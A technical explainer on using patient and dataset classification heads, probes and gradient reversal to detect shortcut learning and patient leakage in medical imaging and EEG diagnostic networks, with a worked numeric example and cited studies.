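# Patient and dataset classification heads as a check on shortcut learning and leakage in medical neural networks

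## What patient and dataset heads are for

Patient heads and dataset heads are extra outputs on a neural network that makes diagnoses from medical images or recordings, such as chest X-rays or EEGs (traces of the brain's electrical activity). A patient head predicts which patient an input came from, and a dataset head predicts which dataset, hospital or scanner produced it. Researchers add them to check whether the features used for diagnosis also identify the patient or the source. If they do, part of the network's test score may come from recognizing the patient or source rather than the disease.

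### The trunk and its heads

Most of these networks have two parts. The trunk is the long stack of shared layers that turns the input into a feature vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The clinical head is the short piece at the end that turns those numbers into a prediction. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, call the trunk the backbone and describe the usual last layer, which weights the features, combines them and outputs a probability. One trunk can serve many outputs. Their networks predict 14 conditions from one shared feature vector, with a separate output for each.

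So an extra head requires no new kind of component. A dataset head has one output per source, a patient head has one output per patient, and both read the same feature vector as the clinical head. A developer can train them with the rest of the network, which also changes the trunk. The developer can also reverse the sign of the gradient these heads send into the trunk, to push the trunk to discard information about the patient or source (gradient reversal). Alternatively, the developer can freeze a trained trunk and fit only the new head, which is then called a probe and measures the features without changing them.

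It helps to check the labels before the scores, because a head can learn only what the labels record. "Dataset", "hospital" and "scanner" often overlap but are not the same thing. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) probed chest X-ray features for their source, but OpenI, the public collection they used, has no hospital labels. They used two metadata fields as stand-ins, so they claimed only that the features reveal those fields. Patient labels can be missing too. Two widely copied brain-tumour MRI collections have no patient identifiers. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) recovered some by matching images to the originals in an older release that included the identifiers.

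### Two errors: the source shortcut and patient leakage

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but fails where the model will be used. A standard example is the chest drain, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A drain in an image is therefore strong evidence of a collapsed lung, but it doesn't help detect the condition in undiagnosed patients. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained a network to detect collapsed lungs and tested it on two sets of images. The AUC was 0.85 on the set where every positive image showed a drain and 0.77 on the set where none did.

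AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the most common score in this field. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, with a tie counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.

The source shortcut is more diffuse than a drain, which is a single object that a radiologist can point to. Suppose one hospital contributes mostly sick patients to a collection and another contributes mostly healthy ones. Their images will differ in many small ways, such as the lettering on the film, how the patient stood, and how the software processed the picture. A network can use any of these differences to identify the hospital, and from that predict the likely diagnosis without learning anything about lungs.

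The best-known case comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Several groups had reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy, and many of them had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this type. Its positives were 408 X-rays that an online repository had gathered from publications and websites, and its negatives came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia, in Spain. Patient overlap cannot explain this drop, because DeGrave and colleagues kept all X-rays of any one patient on the same side of the split.

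DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks generalised no better, and the gap remained when they counted as positive only those Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. X-rays carry small markers that show left and right, and these looked different in the two sources. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the negative image's odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the log odds much less.

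Testing at an outside hospital does not always expose a shortcut, because some cues are also present there. Patient positioning differed between positives and negatives in the Spanish data as well, and networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction in which the beam had passed through the body about as well at new hospitals as at the old ones. A model that relies on such a cue keeps part of its inflated score in the external test. Taking positives and negatives from similar sources did not guarantee that a network would work elsewhere either. Networks trained on the Spanish data, where both groups came from the same region, also did well on data from that source and badly on data from others.

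Joseph Janizek, a co-author of the study, said in a 2021 news article by the University of Washington's Allen School that when all positives come from one dataset and all negatives from another, a system can "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology". The researchers call this worst-case confounding. A dataset head is of little use there because the source labels match the diagnosis labels exactly, so a network could score perfectly on that head by reading either the markers or the lungs. The head starts to be informative once each source contains both sick and healthy patients.

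Patient leakage comes from how the data are split. Many medical datasets hold several images or recordings of each patient. An image-level split assigns these to training and test at random, so a patient in the test set usually has other images in the training set, often with the same diagnosis. A network that recognises the patient can repeat the diagnosis it saw in training. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) calls this identity confounding and argues that a model can learn to recognise the person instead of the disease because it is easier. In the EEG data analysed in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (Ugail, Wirt and Howard, 2026), a classifier trained only to identify people separated depressed from healthy people perfectly when the researchers looked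 up the diagnosis of each person it identified.

In a patient-disjoint split, no patient appears in both the training and test sets. This prevents patient leakage but not the source shortcut, because a new patient from a hospital in the training set still has that hospital's markers on the film. The two heads are therefore separate checks, and passing one is little evidence of passing the other.

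### A constructed example

A hypothetical example with round numbers makes both errors easier to see. Three datasets, A, B and C, each hold 1,000 patients with four images per patient. Each patient has one diagnosis, which applies to all four images. The datasets differ in prevalence, the share of patients with the disease.

| Dataset | Patients | Images | Prevalence | Images with the disease | Images without it |
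|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10% | 400 | 3,600 |
| B | 1,000 | 4,000 | 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 4,000 | 90% | 3,600 | 400 |
| All | 3,000 | 12,000 | 50% | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Suppose a model's only information about an image is which dataset it comes from. Its best policy is to label everyone in A healthy and everyone in C sick, which is right 90% of the time in each. In B, either label is right half of the time. The model's accuracy over the whole collection is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3, or 76.7%, compared with 50% for a model with no information.

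The AUC comes out even more flattering. Let the model give each image its dataset's prevalence as a score: 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Of the diseased images, 1/15 come from A, 1/3 from B and 3/5 from C. For the healthy images the proportions run the other way, with 3/5 from A, 1/3 from B and 1/15 from C. A diseased image outranks a healthy one whenever it comes from a dataset with higher prevalence, which can happen in three ways:

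- diseased from B, healthy from A: 1/3 × 3/5 = 0.20
- diseased from C, healthy from A: 3/5 × 3/5 = 0.36
- diseased from C, healthy from B: 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.20

That makes 0.76. The two images tie when they come from the same dataset, which has a probability of 0.04 + 0.111 + 0.04, or 0.191. A tie counts as half, so ties add 0.096. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.76 + 0.096, or about 0.86.

An AUC of 0.86 would be acceptable for many published diagnostic models, but this model uses no anatomical information. It gives every image in a dataset the same score, so its AUC within any single dataset is exactly 0.5. It misses all 100 patients who have the disease in A and classifies all 100 healthy patients in C as sick.

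Real datasets can resemble this construction. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when each hospital was scored separately. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. The pooled figure overstates how well the network distinguishes patients with pneumonia from those without it within a hospital. It is weaker evidence that the network relied on markers or other traces of the source, because pneumonia at Mount Sinai may also have been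 more severe and easier to see.

Patient leakage is even worse in the constructed example. If an image-level split sends 20% of the images to the test set, the chance that a test image's three companions from the same patient are all in the test set too is about 0.2³, or 0.8%. So more than 99% of the test images have a companion in the training set, and a model that recognises every patient gets all of those right. Under a patient-disjoint split, recognising patients no longer helps because no test patient appears in the training set, but a model that uses only the source still gets 76.7% right.

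### Recoverable, used, and inflating the score

A high score from a patient head or a dataset head is not enough to show that the network relied on shortcuts or leakage. Interpreting the score involves three questions, and each needs its own evidence.

Information is **recoverable** if a head can predict it from the features. A probe's score measures this, provided that it beats the label-only baseline, the score a head could reach from the diagnosis alone. Some papers call recoverable information "leakage", which can be confusing. Bouaziz and colleagues use "source-proxy leakage" to mean that a probe can predict the source from frozen features when no patient is in both the training and test sets. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), a study of digitised pathology slides, uses "leakage" both for cases shared between training and test sets and for patient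 identity that a probe can predict from the features. Only the sharing of cases is leakage in the stricter sense of information passing from training data to test data.

A model uses information about patient identity or the source dataset only if that information changes its clinical prediction. Glocker and colleagues stress that finding the information in the feature vector is not enough to show this. For example, let z be the feature vector, and suppose that the clinical head computes the weighted sum w·z and one output of the dataset head computes v·z. If z changes by some amount d for which w·d = 0 but v·d is not zero, the dataset head's output changes and the diagnosis does not. Such changes exist unless v is a multiple of w. If training has made v a multiple of w, any change in z that affects one output also affects the other, so the source and the diagnosis cannot be separated. A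 probe can score well in either case.

Real features show the gap too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, could read a patient's sex from chest X-ray features with an AUC of 0.942. When they subtracted the part of the features that varied linearly with sex and retrained the clinical classifier, its AUC for chest findings dropped by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it the same way lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.018. This test covers only linear use. A small neural network could still read sex from the cleaned features with an AUC of 0.97, so a clinical head with more layers might have used the remaining information.

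**Does the information inflate the test score?** A patient or dataset head cannot determine this, because the answer depends on the split and on where the model will be used. In the constructed example, a network that recognises every patient it has seen and relies on that for its diagnoses has a near-perfect test score under an image-level split and a far lower one under a patient-disjoint split, although it works the same way both times. For source information, the check is to compare the pooled score with the score within each dataset, then test the model at a hospital that contributed no training data. Even that last test can miss a cue that also holds at the new hospital, as patient positioning did in the COVID-19 study.

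## How to attach and train the heads

Each extra head trains on its own labels. The set-ups differ in whether the head's errors are also used to update the trunk and, if so, whether those updates aim to reduce or increase the errors.

A network trains in small steps. At each step the software computes a loss, a number that rises as the predictions get worse, and the gradient of that loss, which gives the effect of each weight on it. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A network with a clinical head, a patient head and a dataset head has three losses, L_c, L_p and L_d, and the trunk's weights θ move by a mixture of three gradients:

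θ ← θ − η (∇L_c + s_p ∇L_p + s_d ∇L_d)

Here η is the step size, ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ, and s_p and s_d are the numbers by which the developer scales the patient and dataset gradients. The heads have weights of their own, φ_p and φ_d, and these follow their own loss at full strength:

φ_p ← φ_p − η ∇L_p and φ_d ← φ_d − η ∇L_d

In these two rules, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the head's own weights. Neither rule contains s, so each head keeps learning to classify correctly regardless of how its gradient affects the trunk.

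Suppose one trunk weight, currently 1.00, controls how strongly the features respond to the markers on the film. The clinical gradient for this weight is 0.2, so raising it would make the diagnosis slightly worse. The dataset gradient is −0.5, so raising it would help the dataset head. The step size is 0.1 and there is no patient head. With s_d = 0, clinical training alone lowers the weight to 0.98, which weakens the response to the markers. With s_d = 1, joint training raises it to 1.00 − 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 1.03, which strengthens the response. With s_d = −1, the weight falls to 0.93.

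| Set-up | Scale s | What trains the trunk | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a frozen trunk | none | nothing; training is over | What can a head read from the finished model's features? |
| Head alongside, gradient stopped | 0 | the clinical loss alone | How does recoverable information change during clinical training? |
| Joint training | positive | the clinical loss and the head's loss | Does learning to name patients or sources help the diagnosis? |
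| Gradient reversal | negative | the clinical loss, against the head | Can the network still diagnose when training pushes this information out? |

### Reading the features without changing them

The probe is the right default for a check. The developer runs every image through the frozen trunk once and saves the feature vectors, then trains a new head on some of the vectors and scores it on the rest. In the constructed example, 12,000 images with 1,000 features each make 12 million numbers, or about 48 megabytes at the usual four bytes per number, so a developer can fit dozens of heads in an afternoon.

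Bouaziz and colleagues fitted linear heads this way to features taken just before the task-specific classifier and reported each head's accuracy next to the model's clinical score.

Many trunks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using running averages. In training mode, these averages keep changing even when the trunk is frozen and receives no gradient. The developer should therefore switch the trunk to evaluation mode before saving any features. Otherwise the probe's features will come from a slightly different model than the one under test.

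A head can also train alongside the clinical head with its gradient stopped (s = 0), so that it learns from the features without changing them. This produces a curve of the head's score over the whole of training. If the dataset head's score is high from the first epoch (one pass through the training data), the source was easy to read from the features before the clinical labels had much effect. If the score climbs later, clinical training made the source easier to read.

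In principle the trunk trains exactly as it would without the head, but a developer can link their training by accident. Some training code clips the gradient by limiting its total length over all weights, so a large gradient in the patient head also shrinks the trunk's step. A rule that stops training when the sum of all losses stops falling also links them, because the patient head's loss then affects which version of the trunk the developer keeps.

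The head's final score also tends to be too low because the trunk keeps changing while the head trains. The head is therefore always partly fitted to features from earlier steps. It's better to use this head for the curve and to fit a new probe to the finished trunk for the score reported in the paper.

### Why a jointly trained head is a poor measurement

When s is positive, training pushes the trunk to learn features that identify the patient or the source. The head's score then measures what the trunk can learn when trained to recognise them, rather than what the clinical model would have learned alone. A jointly trained dataset head can score 99% even if the same network, trained without the head, would have ignored the source entirely.

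The mistake is easy to make because joint training is the usual way to give a network several outputs. Code that adds the three losses sets both s_p and s_d to 1.

Joint training is legitimate when the aim is to improve the diagnosis. In *PC-MCL*, Jeong and Kim (2026) trained a network to classify lung sounds and added a head that predicts whether two breathing cycles come from the same patient. They were worried that models learn the acoustics of particular patients, and argued that learning patient characteristics explicitly would give the network richer features. They weighted the head's loss at 0.1, based on a search on validation data.

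The clinical measure was the mean of sensitivity (the share of abnormal sounds classified as abnormal) and specificity (the share of normal sounds classified as normal). Adding the patient-matching head to an otherwise complete model raised this mean from 64.28% to 65.37%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points over five runs. Specificity rose by 2.4 points and sensitivity fell by 0.2 points.

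Jeong and Kim wrote that the extra head absorbs the patient's acoustic signature, so the main classifier can focus on pathology. They report only clinical scores, which can't confirm this explanation. With s = 0.1, the head pushes patient information into the shared features, where the clinical head can use it too. One could test the explanation by training the network with and without the extra head, freezing both trunks, and fitting a new patient probe of the same design to each. A higher probe score on the trunk trained with the extra head still wouldn't establish whether the clinical head uses the patient information.

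### Gradient reversal and negative loss weights

Gradient reversal sets s below zero, usually with a gradient reversal layer between the trunk and the extra head. *CAT-Net* (2025), a network that decodes spoken tones from brain and muscle signals, credits the layer to Ganin and colleagues (2016) and gives its formula. In the forward pass, the layer returns its input unchanged, R(z) = z. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by −λ, where λ is positive, so s = −λ. Papers often call the whole method domain-adversarial training, or DANN after Ganin and colleagues' domain-adversarial neural network.

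A linear dataset head with weight matrix V computes the scores Vz + b from the features z and turns them into probabilities p, one per dataset. Let t be the correct answer, written as a 1 for the true dataset and a 0 for each of the others. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to z is then Vᵀ(p − t), but the trunk receives −λVᵀ(p − t) instead. The head's own weights get the ordinary gradient, so the head learns to identify the dataset while the trunk learns to make it harder to identify from the features.

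*Causal-Adversarial Probing of Clinical Covariates for Prostate MRI Grading* (2026) adds an extra head to a network that grades prostate cancer. The head learns to predict a clinical variable from the MRI features, while the trunk receives the reversed gradient from that head and the normal gradient from the grading head. The study trains a separate model for each variable and compares it with a baseline that has no reversal. Doctors don't need to supply the variable when they use the model, because only training requires it.

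A negative loss weight looks similar but has a different effect. The developer multiplies the head's whole loss by a negative number and minimises the total loss. This reverses the gradient for the head's own weights as well as the trunk's, so the head learns to give wrong answers.

Cross-entropy has no upper bound. The loss is 1.10 if the head gives the true dataset a probability of 1/3, and 6.91 if it gives a probability of 0.001. With a weight of −1, these losses add −1.10 and −6.91 to the total, so the optimizer can keep lowering the total by making the head more confidently wrong.

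A negative loss weight can leave the source of an image as readable from the trunk's features as joint training does, which may be the reverse of what the developer wanted. Gradient reversal trains the head to lower its loss and the trunk to raise it, whereas a negative loss weight trains both to raise it. The head can only be reliably wrong about every image if the features reveal the right answer. A head that chooses between two hospitals and is always wrong provides as much information as one that is always right, because anyone can swap its answers.

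You can recognize this mistake by a score well below chance on held-out data. *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI* (Daouk, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports such a score for a head that predicts the stain on kidney slides. They saw it when they varied the loss weight in a test adapted from Brown and colleagues (2023).

To judge a paper, a reader has to know which of these methods the researchers used, and the text often doesn't make this clear. The abstract of *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement* (2022) describes minimising the depression loss and maximising the speaker loss, which fits either method. A formula can also be misleading when read alone. In *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training* (2022), Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues write the total loss as the clinical loss minus λ times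 the losses of three heads, for age, gender and ethnicity. That formula alone would describe a negative loss weight. But in their next formula the main network minimises the total and the heads maximise it, so the heads minimise their own losses. The researchers implement this with a reversal layer.

The pseudocode below covers every set-up. The function `scale_grad` returns its input unchanged, because s × z + (1 − s) × z = z, but only the first term lets a gradient through.

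```
def scale_grad(z, s):
    return s * z + (1 - s) * stop_gradient(z)

# train the heads with the clinical model
for x, diagnosis, patient, source in batches:
    z = trunk(x)
    loss = clinical_loss(clinical_head(z), diagnosis)
         + cross_entropy(patient_head(scale_grad(z, s_p)), patient)
         + cross_entropy(dataset_head(scale_grad(z, s_d)), source)
    take_step(loss, [trunk, clinical_head, patient_head, dataset_head])

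# probe the finished trunk
set_evaluation_mode(trunk)
for x, source in probe_batches:
    z = stop_gradient(trunk(x))
    take_step(cross_entropy(new_head(z), source), [new_head])
```

Reported strengths are hard to compare between papers. *CAT-Net* multiplies its subject head's whole loss by 0.05 and also reverses the gradient with λ, so the trunk receives −0.05λ times the head's gradient and the head trains at 0.05 of full strength. The trunk's gradient also depends on the factor Vᵀ, because a head with larger weights sends a larger gradient for the same error. A value of s that works in one network is therefore a poor guide for another, and developers usually search for it. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) chose 0.5 after trying several values on a held-out validation fold, looking for one that made the hospital harder to predict while keeping disease classification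 accurate.

Reversal can serve as a measurement of the clinical model if the same model is also trained without it for comparison. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) trained three families of speech models with and without a reversed speaker head, once with speakers shared between the training and test sets and once with no shared speakers. The comparison shows whether the depression score drops when training suppresses the speaker's identity.

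The reversed head's own score is weaker evidence, because it may be at chance either because the features no longer reveal the source or because the trunk changes faster than the head can adapt. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer* (2026) criticises medical imaging studies that use reversal and claim invariance without measuring how much site information remains. Rohanian and colleagues train a new attacker on the encoder's output, and count the model as private only if the attacker does no better than always guessing the most common class.

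### The entropy loss and the untrained head

Another way to push out source information uses no source labels. Entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its probabilities over the K possible answers:

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

The entropy of the head's output is zero when the head assigns all probability to one class, and reaches its maximum of log K (1.10 for three datasets) when each of the K classes gets probability 1/K. Daouk and colleagues used entropy as the stain head's loss, with a negative weight, so that minimising the total loss pushes the head's predictions towards an even spread over the four stains. Entropy doesn't depend on the true label, so a developer can also apply it to images with no recorded source.

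The weakness is that the head can reach the maximum without any change to the trunk. If V is zero and the entries of b are equal, the head gives every dataset a probability of 1/K for every image, even if the features identify the source perfectly. The trunk then receives no gradient from the head, because that gradient passes through Vᵀ.

A head that never trains on labels will score about at chance, even if its outputs differ sharply between datasets, because the random starting weights determine which output matches which dataset. Some random heads will do better than chance and others worse, but with K datasets their average accuracy is 1/K.

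The same problem appears when a developer sets a head's loss weight to zero. Setting s = 0 in the update equation stops the head's gradient from reaching the trunk, but the head still trains normally on the trunk's features. A loss weight of zero also stops the head itself from training. In the study by Daouk and colleagues, the stain head got about 25% right at a weight of zero, which is chance for four stains. A network they trained only to name the stain was almost perfect on the same kind of image. The 25% reflects an untrained head, so it gives no information about the trunk.

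One repair is to alternate two steps. First the head trains on the source labels while the trunk stays fixed, and then the trunk trains to raise the head's entropy while the head stays fixed. Because the head has learned to partly distinguish the sources, the trunk has to change the features to raise its entropy. The drawback is that the method now needs source labels. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey, describes a related "confusing loss" that trains the subject head on both real and randomised labels. All of these methods need a fresh probe trained on real labels at the end.

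### Which layer the head should read

To check the diagnosis, the extra head should take the same feature vector as the clinical head. An earlier layer may contain information that later layers discard, and the clinical outputs, such as probabilities for 14 findings, may lack information that was available to the clinical head. Comparing several layers is still useful because it shows roughly where in the network the patient or source becomes harder to identify.

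Some networks produce more than one set of features to which a head could be attached. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* distinguishes the 512 numbers its backbone outputs from the output of a smaller projection head, which is also rescaled to a fixed length. A developer who reuses only the backbone at a new hospital should probe those 512 numbers, because a low score on the projected features could mean only that the projection removed site information that remains in the backbone's output.

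Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing Medical Case-Based Explanations Through Disentanglement*, use an encoder that produces separate vectors for medical features, identity and everything else needed to rebuild the image. The disease classifier reads the medical vector and the identity classifier reads the identity vector. They want a high identity score because they later replace the identity vector to anonymise the image. Testing whether the disease classifier also has access to the patient's identity would require fitting a new patient probe to the medical vector.

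The choice of layer matters even more when s is non-zero, because the head then changes only the layers below the point where it is attached. *Multi-Center Fetal Brain Tissue Annotation (FeTA) Challenge 2022 Results* describes an example from a competition to label tissue in MRI scans of fetal brains. The team Bluebrune trained two separate networks, each with a reversed head that predicts which of two sites a scan came from. One head was attached to the bottleneck, the most compressed layer in the middle of the network, and the other to the last feature map before the output. The team averaged the two networks' predictions.

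Both are worth trying because Bluebrune's networks were U-Nets, in which extra connections carry detail around the bottleneck directly to later layers. A head at the bottleneck doesn't receive that detail, so site information can still reach the output through those connections.

### Linear and non-linear heads

A linear head computes one weighted sum of the features per answer. A non-linear head adds at least one layer between the features and the answers, so it can detect combinations that no weighted sum can express. When the clinical head is linear, as the last layer usually is, a linear probe is a fair test of what information that head could use directly. A non-linear probe comes closer to detecting all the information in the features. The two probes can give very different results, as Kim and colleagues found for patient sex after removing the information about it that a linear probe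 could detect.

A stronger head also memorises its training data more easily. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) measured this in clinical heads on frozen chest X-ray features, using an attack that guesses which patients were in the training data. On features from one encoder, RAD-DINO, the attack had an AUC of 0.694 against a linear head and 0.907 against a head with an extra layer. The larger head was no better at its clinical task, with an AUC of 0.766 compared with 0.772 for the linear head. These heads predicted disease rather than identity, but a patient head with an extra layer can memorise its training images in the same way, so its score is meaningful only on images it was not trained on.

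The choice between a linear and a non-linear head sometimes hardly matters. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) used linear probes on five EEG encoders to predict which of two datasets each recording came from. Every encoder reached an AUC of 1.000, even after the features were compressed to 50 numbers, so a non-linear head could not have improved the score. The study also notes that such a result can't be used to rank the encoders.

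I would expect most features to fall somewhere between these cases, so it makes sense to report both heads.

### Thousands of patients, or one pair at a time

With 1,000 features and three datasets, a dataset head has only 3,003 weights, counting one constant per dataset, while a patient head for the 3,000 patients in the constructed example has 3,003,000. If the developer keeps one of each patient's four images for testing, the patient head has only three examples of each patient to learn from. A poor score could then mean that the features contain little information about identity, or that three examples were too few.

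A patient classification head has no output for a new patient. It can be tested only on further images of patients in its training set, so it needs a different data split from the clinical head.

Montenegro and Cardoso give the large number of patients and the few images of each as the reason to replace the patient classifier with a Siamese network, which passes two images through the same layers and compares the results. Let d be the distance between the identity features of two images. Their loss for an image, a second image of the same patient and an image of someone else is

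d²(same patient) + max(0.1 − d²(different patient), 0)

The first term pulls images of one patient together, and the second pushes different patients apart until their squared distance reaches 0.1. Two patients at a squared distance of 0.04 add 0.06 to the loss, and two at 0.2 add nothing.

The same idea works as a probe. The developer saves the frozen trunk's features for both images, takes the absolute difference between the two values of each feature, and fits a head to classify the pair as "same patient" or "different patient". The developer can test this head on patients absent from both its training data and the trunk's. Jeong and Kim's version is harder to use this way because they join the two breathing cycles into one recording before it enters the trunk. The comparison then happens inside the trunk, which produces no separate feature vector for each cycle.

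A head trained on pairs of images can reach high accuracy without recognising patients if the "different patient" examples are chosen at random. The constructed example contains 18,000 same-patient pairs and about 72 million different-patient pairs, so the developer has to sample the latter. Suppose the sample is random and as large as the set of same-patient pairs. Two images of one patient always share a dataset and a diagnosis, while two images of different patients share both only 23.8% of the time. A head that predicts "same patient" whenever dataset and diagnosis match is therefore correct on all the same-patient pairs and 76.2% of the different-patient pairs, for an overall accuracy of 88.1%.

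Drawing the different-patient pairs from the same dataset and with the same diagnosis fixes this. Jeong and Kim matched their harder different-patient pairs on pathology only. These pairs raised the clinical score from 64.76% to 65.37%, a difference within the spread of repeated runs. Matching matters much more for a probe, because without it the score mixes patient identity with everything else that two images of one patient share.

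A high pair score can also make identification look easier than it is. If a head wrongly matches 1% of different-patient pairs, comparing a new image with one image from each of 2,999 other patients would produce about 30 false matches, and the right patient may be hard to find among them. The many-class head tests identification directly, while the pair head tests whether the features contain enough information to tell two people apart.

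### Running both heads on one network

Fitting both heads as probes is simple, since neither affects the trunk or the other head. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* did this with two frozen pathology encoders, one that averages the features of small image patches and one trained on whole slides. One probe predicted the patient, using only patients with several slides, and another predicted the institution that supplied the tissue. Both probes did far better than chance on both encoders, and did better on the whole-slide encoder than on the patch-averaging one.

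Training both heads with a non-zero s needs more care because their labels overlap. If each patient appears in only one dataset, the patient's identity also determines the dataset. A positive s_p then trains the trunk to encode dataset information while a negative s_d trains it to remove that information. *DyAMNet*, a network that identifies people from their EEGs, combines these signs. Its identity head classifies 127 people with a positive gradient, and a reversed head predicts whether a recording comes from the source or the target domain. The positive sign makes sense there because the network's purpose is identification. In a diagnostic network, it would train the trunk to encode patient identity, which the patient head is meant to detect.

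Reversing the patient head conflicts with learning the diagnosis. Where each patient has a single diagnosis, the patient's identity determines it, so features that contained no information about the patient would contain none about the disease. The dataset head has a milder form of this problem whenever prevalence differs between sources. A strongly negative s can therefore lower the clinical score even in a network that took no shortcut.

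Identifying the source of a recording may take several heads. *CRCC* (2026), a method for training EEG networks on data from many places, puts separate heads for data source, electrode density and recording equipment behind one reversal layer during pre-training, when the main task is to reconstruct the signal. If equipment varies within datasets, separate labels let a developer see whether equipment alone could explain a high dataset score.

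New heads start with random weights, so their first gradients are large and mostly noise. When s is not zero, this noise reaches the trunk, which may already be well trained. *Multi-task pre-training of deep neural networks for digital pathology* (2020) therefore freezes the trunk during a warm-up phase, until the heads have learned something useful. It also uses a larger step size for the heads than for the trunk, so that the heads adapt quickly. Each image in the study belongs to one task, and only that task's head is active for it. Turning heads off for individual images is also useful when some images lack a patient identifier, because those images can still train the clinical and dataset heads while the patient head skips them.

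It is sensible to train the clinical model alone and fit both probes to it before trying any other value of s. Those two scores describe the model intended for use. If the developer then changes s_p and s_d one at a time and fits new probes after each run, only one planned change can explain any difference in the features or the clinical score. Repeating each run with new random starting weights shows how much of that difference is noise.

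## Splits, chance levels and control runs

A probe's score depends on the features, on which patients appear in the probe's training and test data, and on how well the probe could do from the diagnosis alone.

### A split for each head

The clinical head needs a patient-disjoint split, with no patient in both the training and test sets, because doctors will use the model on patients who have no records in its training data. M. A. Little restates this argument in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, a debate about how to test diagnostic models. Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite a review in which 28 of 62 diagnostic studies with repeated measurements had instead assigned individual records to training and test at random.

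Some researchers defend putting the same patients in both the training and test sets. They argue that patients vary so much that a patient-disjoint split can leave whole types of patient out of the training set, which makes the model look worse than it is. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of this effect in their data but concluded that it could not explain the whole gap between the two kinds of split. When the training set lacks some types of patient, the remedy is to train on more patients.

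The dataset head also needs a patient-disjoint split. Each patient usually belongs to one dataset, so under an image-level split the head could identify a patient from the training set and output that patient's dataset label. With new patients, it has to use features that images from the same source share.

Testing the patient head requires new images of patients in its training set, preferably from another visit. Images from one visit share the exposure settings, the patient's posture and any tubes or wires, so the head might recognise the visit instead of the person. Using a separate visit limits the test to patients with at least two visits, who are probably sicker than the rest.

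If the trunk was trained on these patients, a high score may mean that it memorised them as individuals. If a head fitted to patients the trunk never saw also scores well, the features must capture traits that distinguish people in general, such as the shape of the ribs.

*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) provides evidence that features can identify patients through general traits, without memorisation. The study re-identified patients from the features of five pretrained encoders (reusable trunks), none of which had been trained for that purpose. One of them, DINO-ViT, was not trained on medical images, so it can't have memorised the patients. For another, AnatCL, three anatomical descriptors identified patients almost as well as the full features did.

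The constructed example has enough images for all of these tests. Suppose the fourth image of every patient comes from a later visit. The trunk trains on images 1 to 3 of 2,000 patients and on no images of the other 1,000.

| Head | Fitted to | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical head | images 1–3 of the 2,000 training patients | the 1,000 new patients |
| Dataset probe | 500 of the new patients | the other 500 new patients |
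| Patient probe for the trunk's own patients | images 1–3 of 1,000 training patients | image 4 of the same patients |
| Patient probe for new patients | images 1–3 of the 1,000 new patients | image 4 of the same patients |

Both patient probes choose among 1,000 people, so their scores are comparable. If the probe scores 40% on patients used to train the trunk and the other scores 38% on new patients, the features mostly reflect general traits. If the second probe scores only 3%, the trunk has mostly learned particular individuals. General traits are a problem for anyone who reuses the trunk, because a new clinical head trained under an image-level split could use them even in patients the trunk has never seen.

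### What a head can score from the diagnosis alone

In the constructed example, a dataset head that guesses at random is right 33.3% of the time. But the diagnosis is also correlated with the dataset, since 3,600 of the 6,000 healthy images come from A and 3,600 of the 6,000 diseased images come from C. A head that predicts A for every healthy image and C for every diseased one is right on 7,200 of 12,000 images, which gives a label-only baseline of 60%. A good clinical model has to encode the diagnosis, so a dataset probe on its features could get close to 60% even if they contained no other information about the source.

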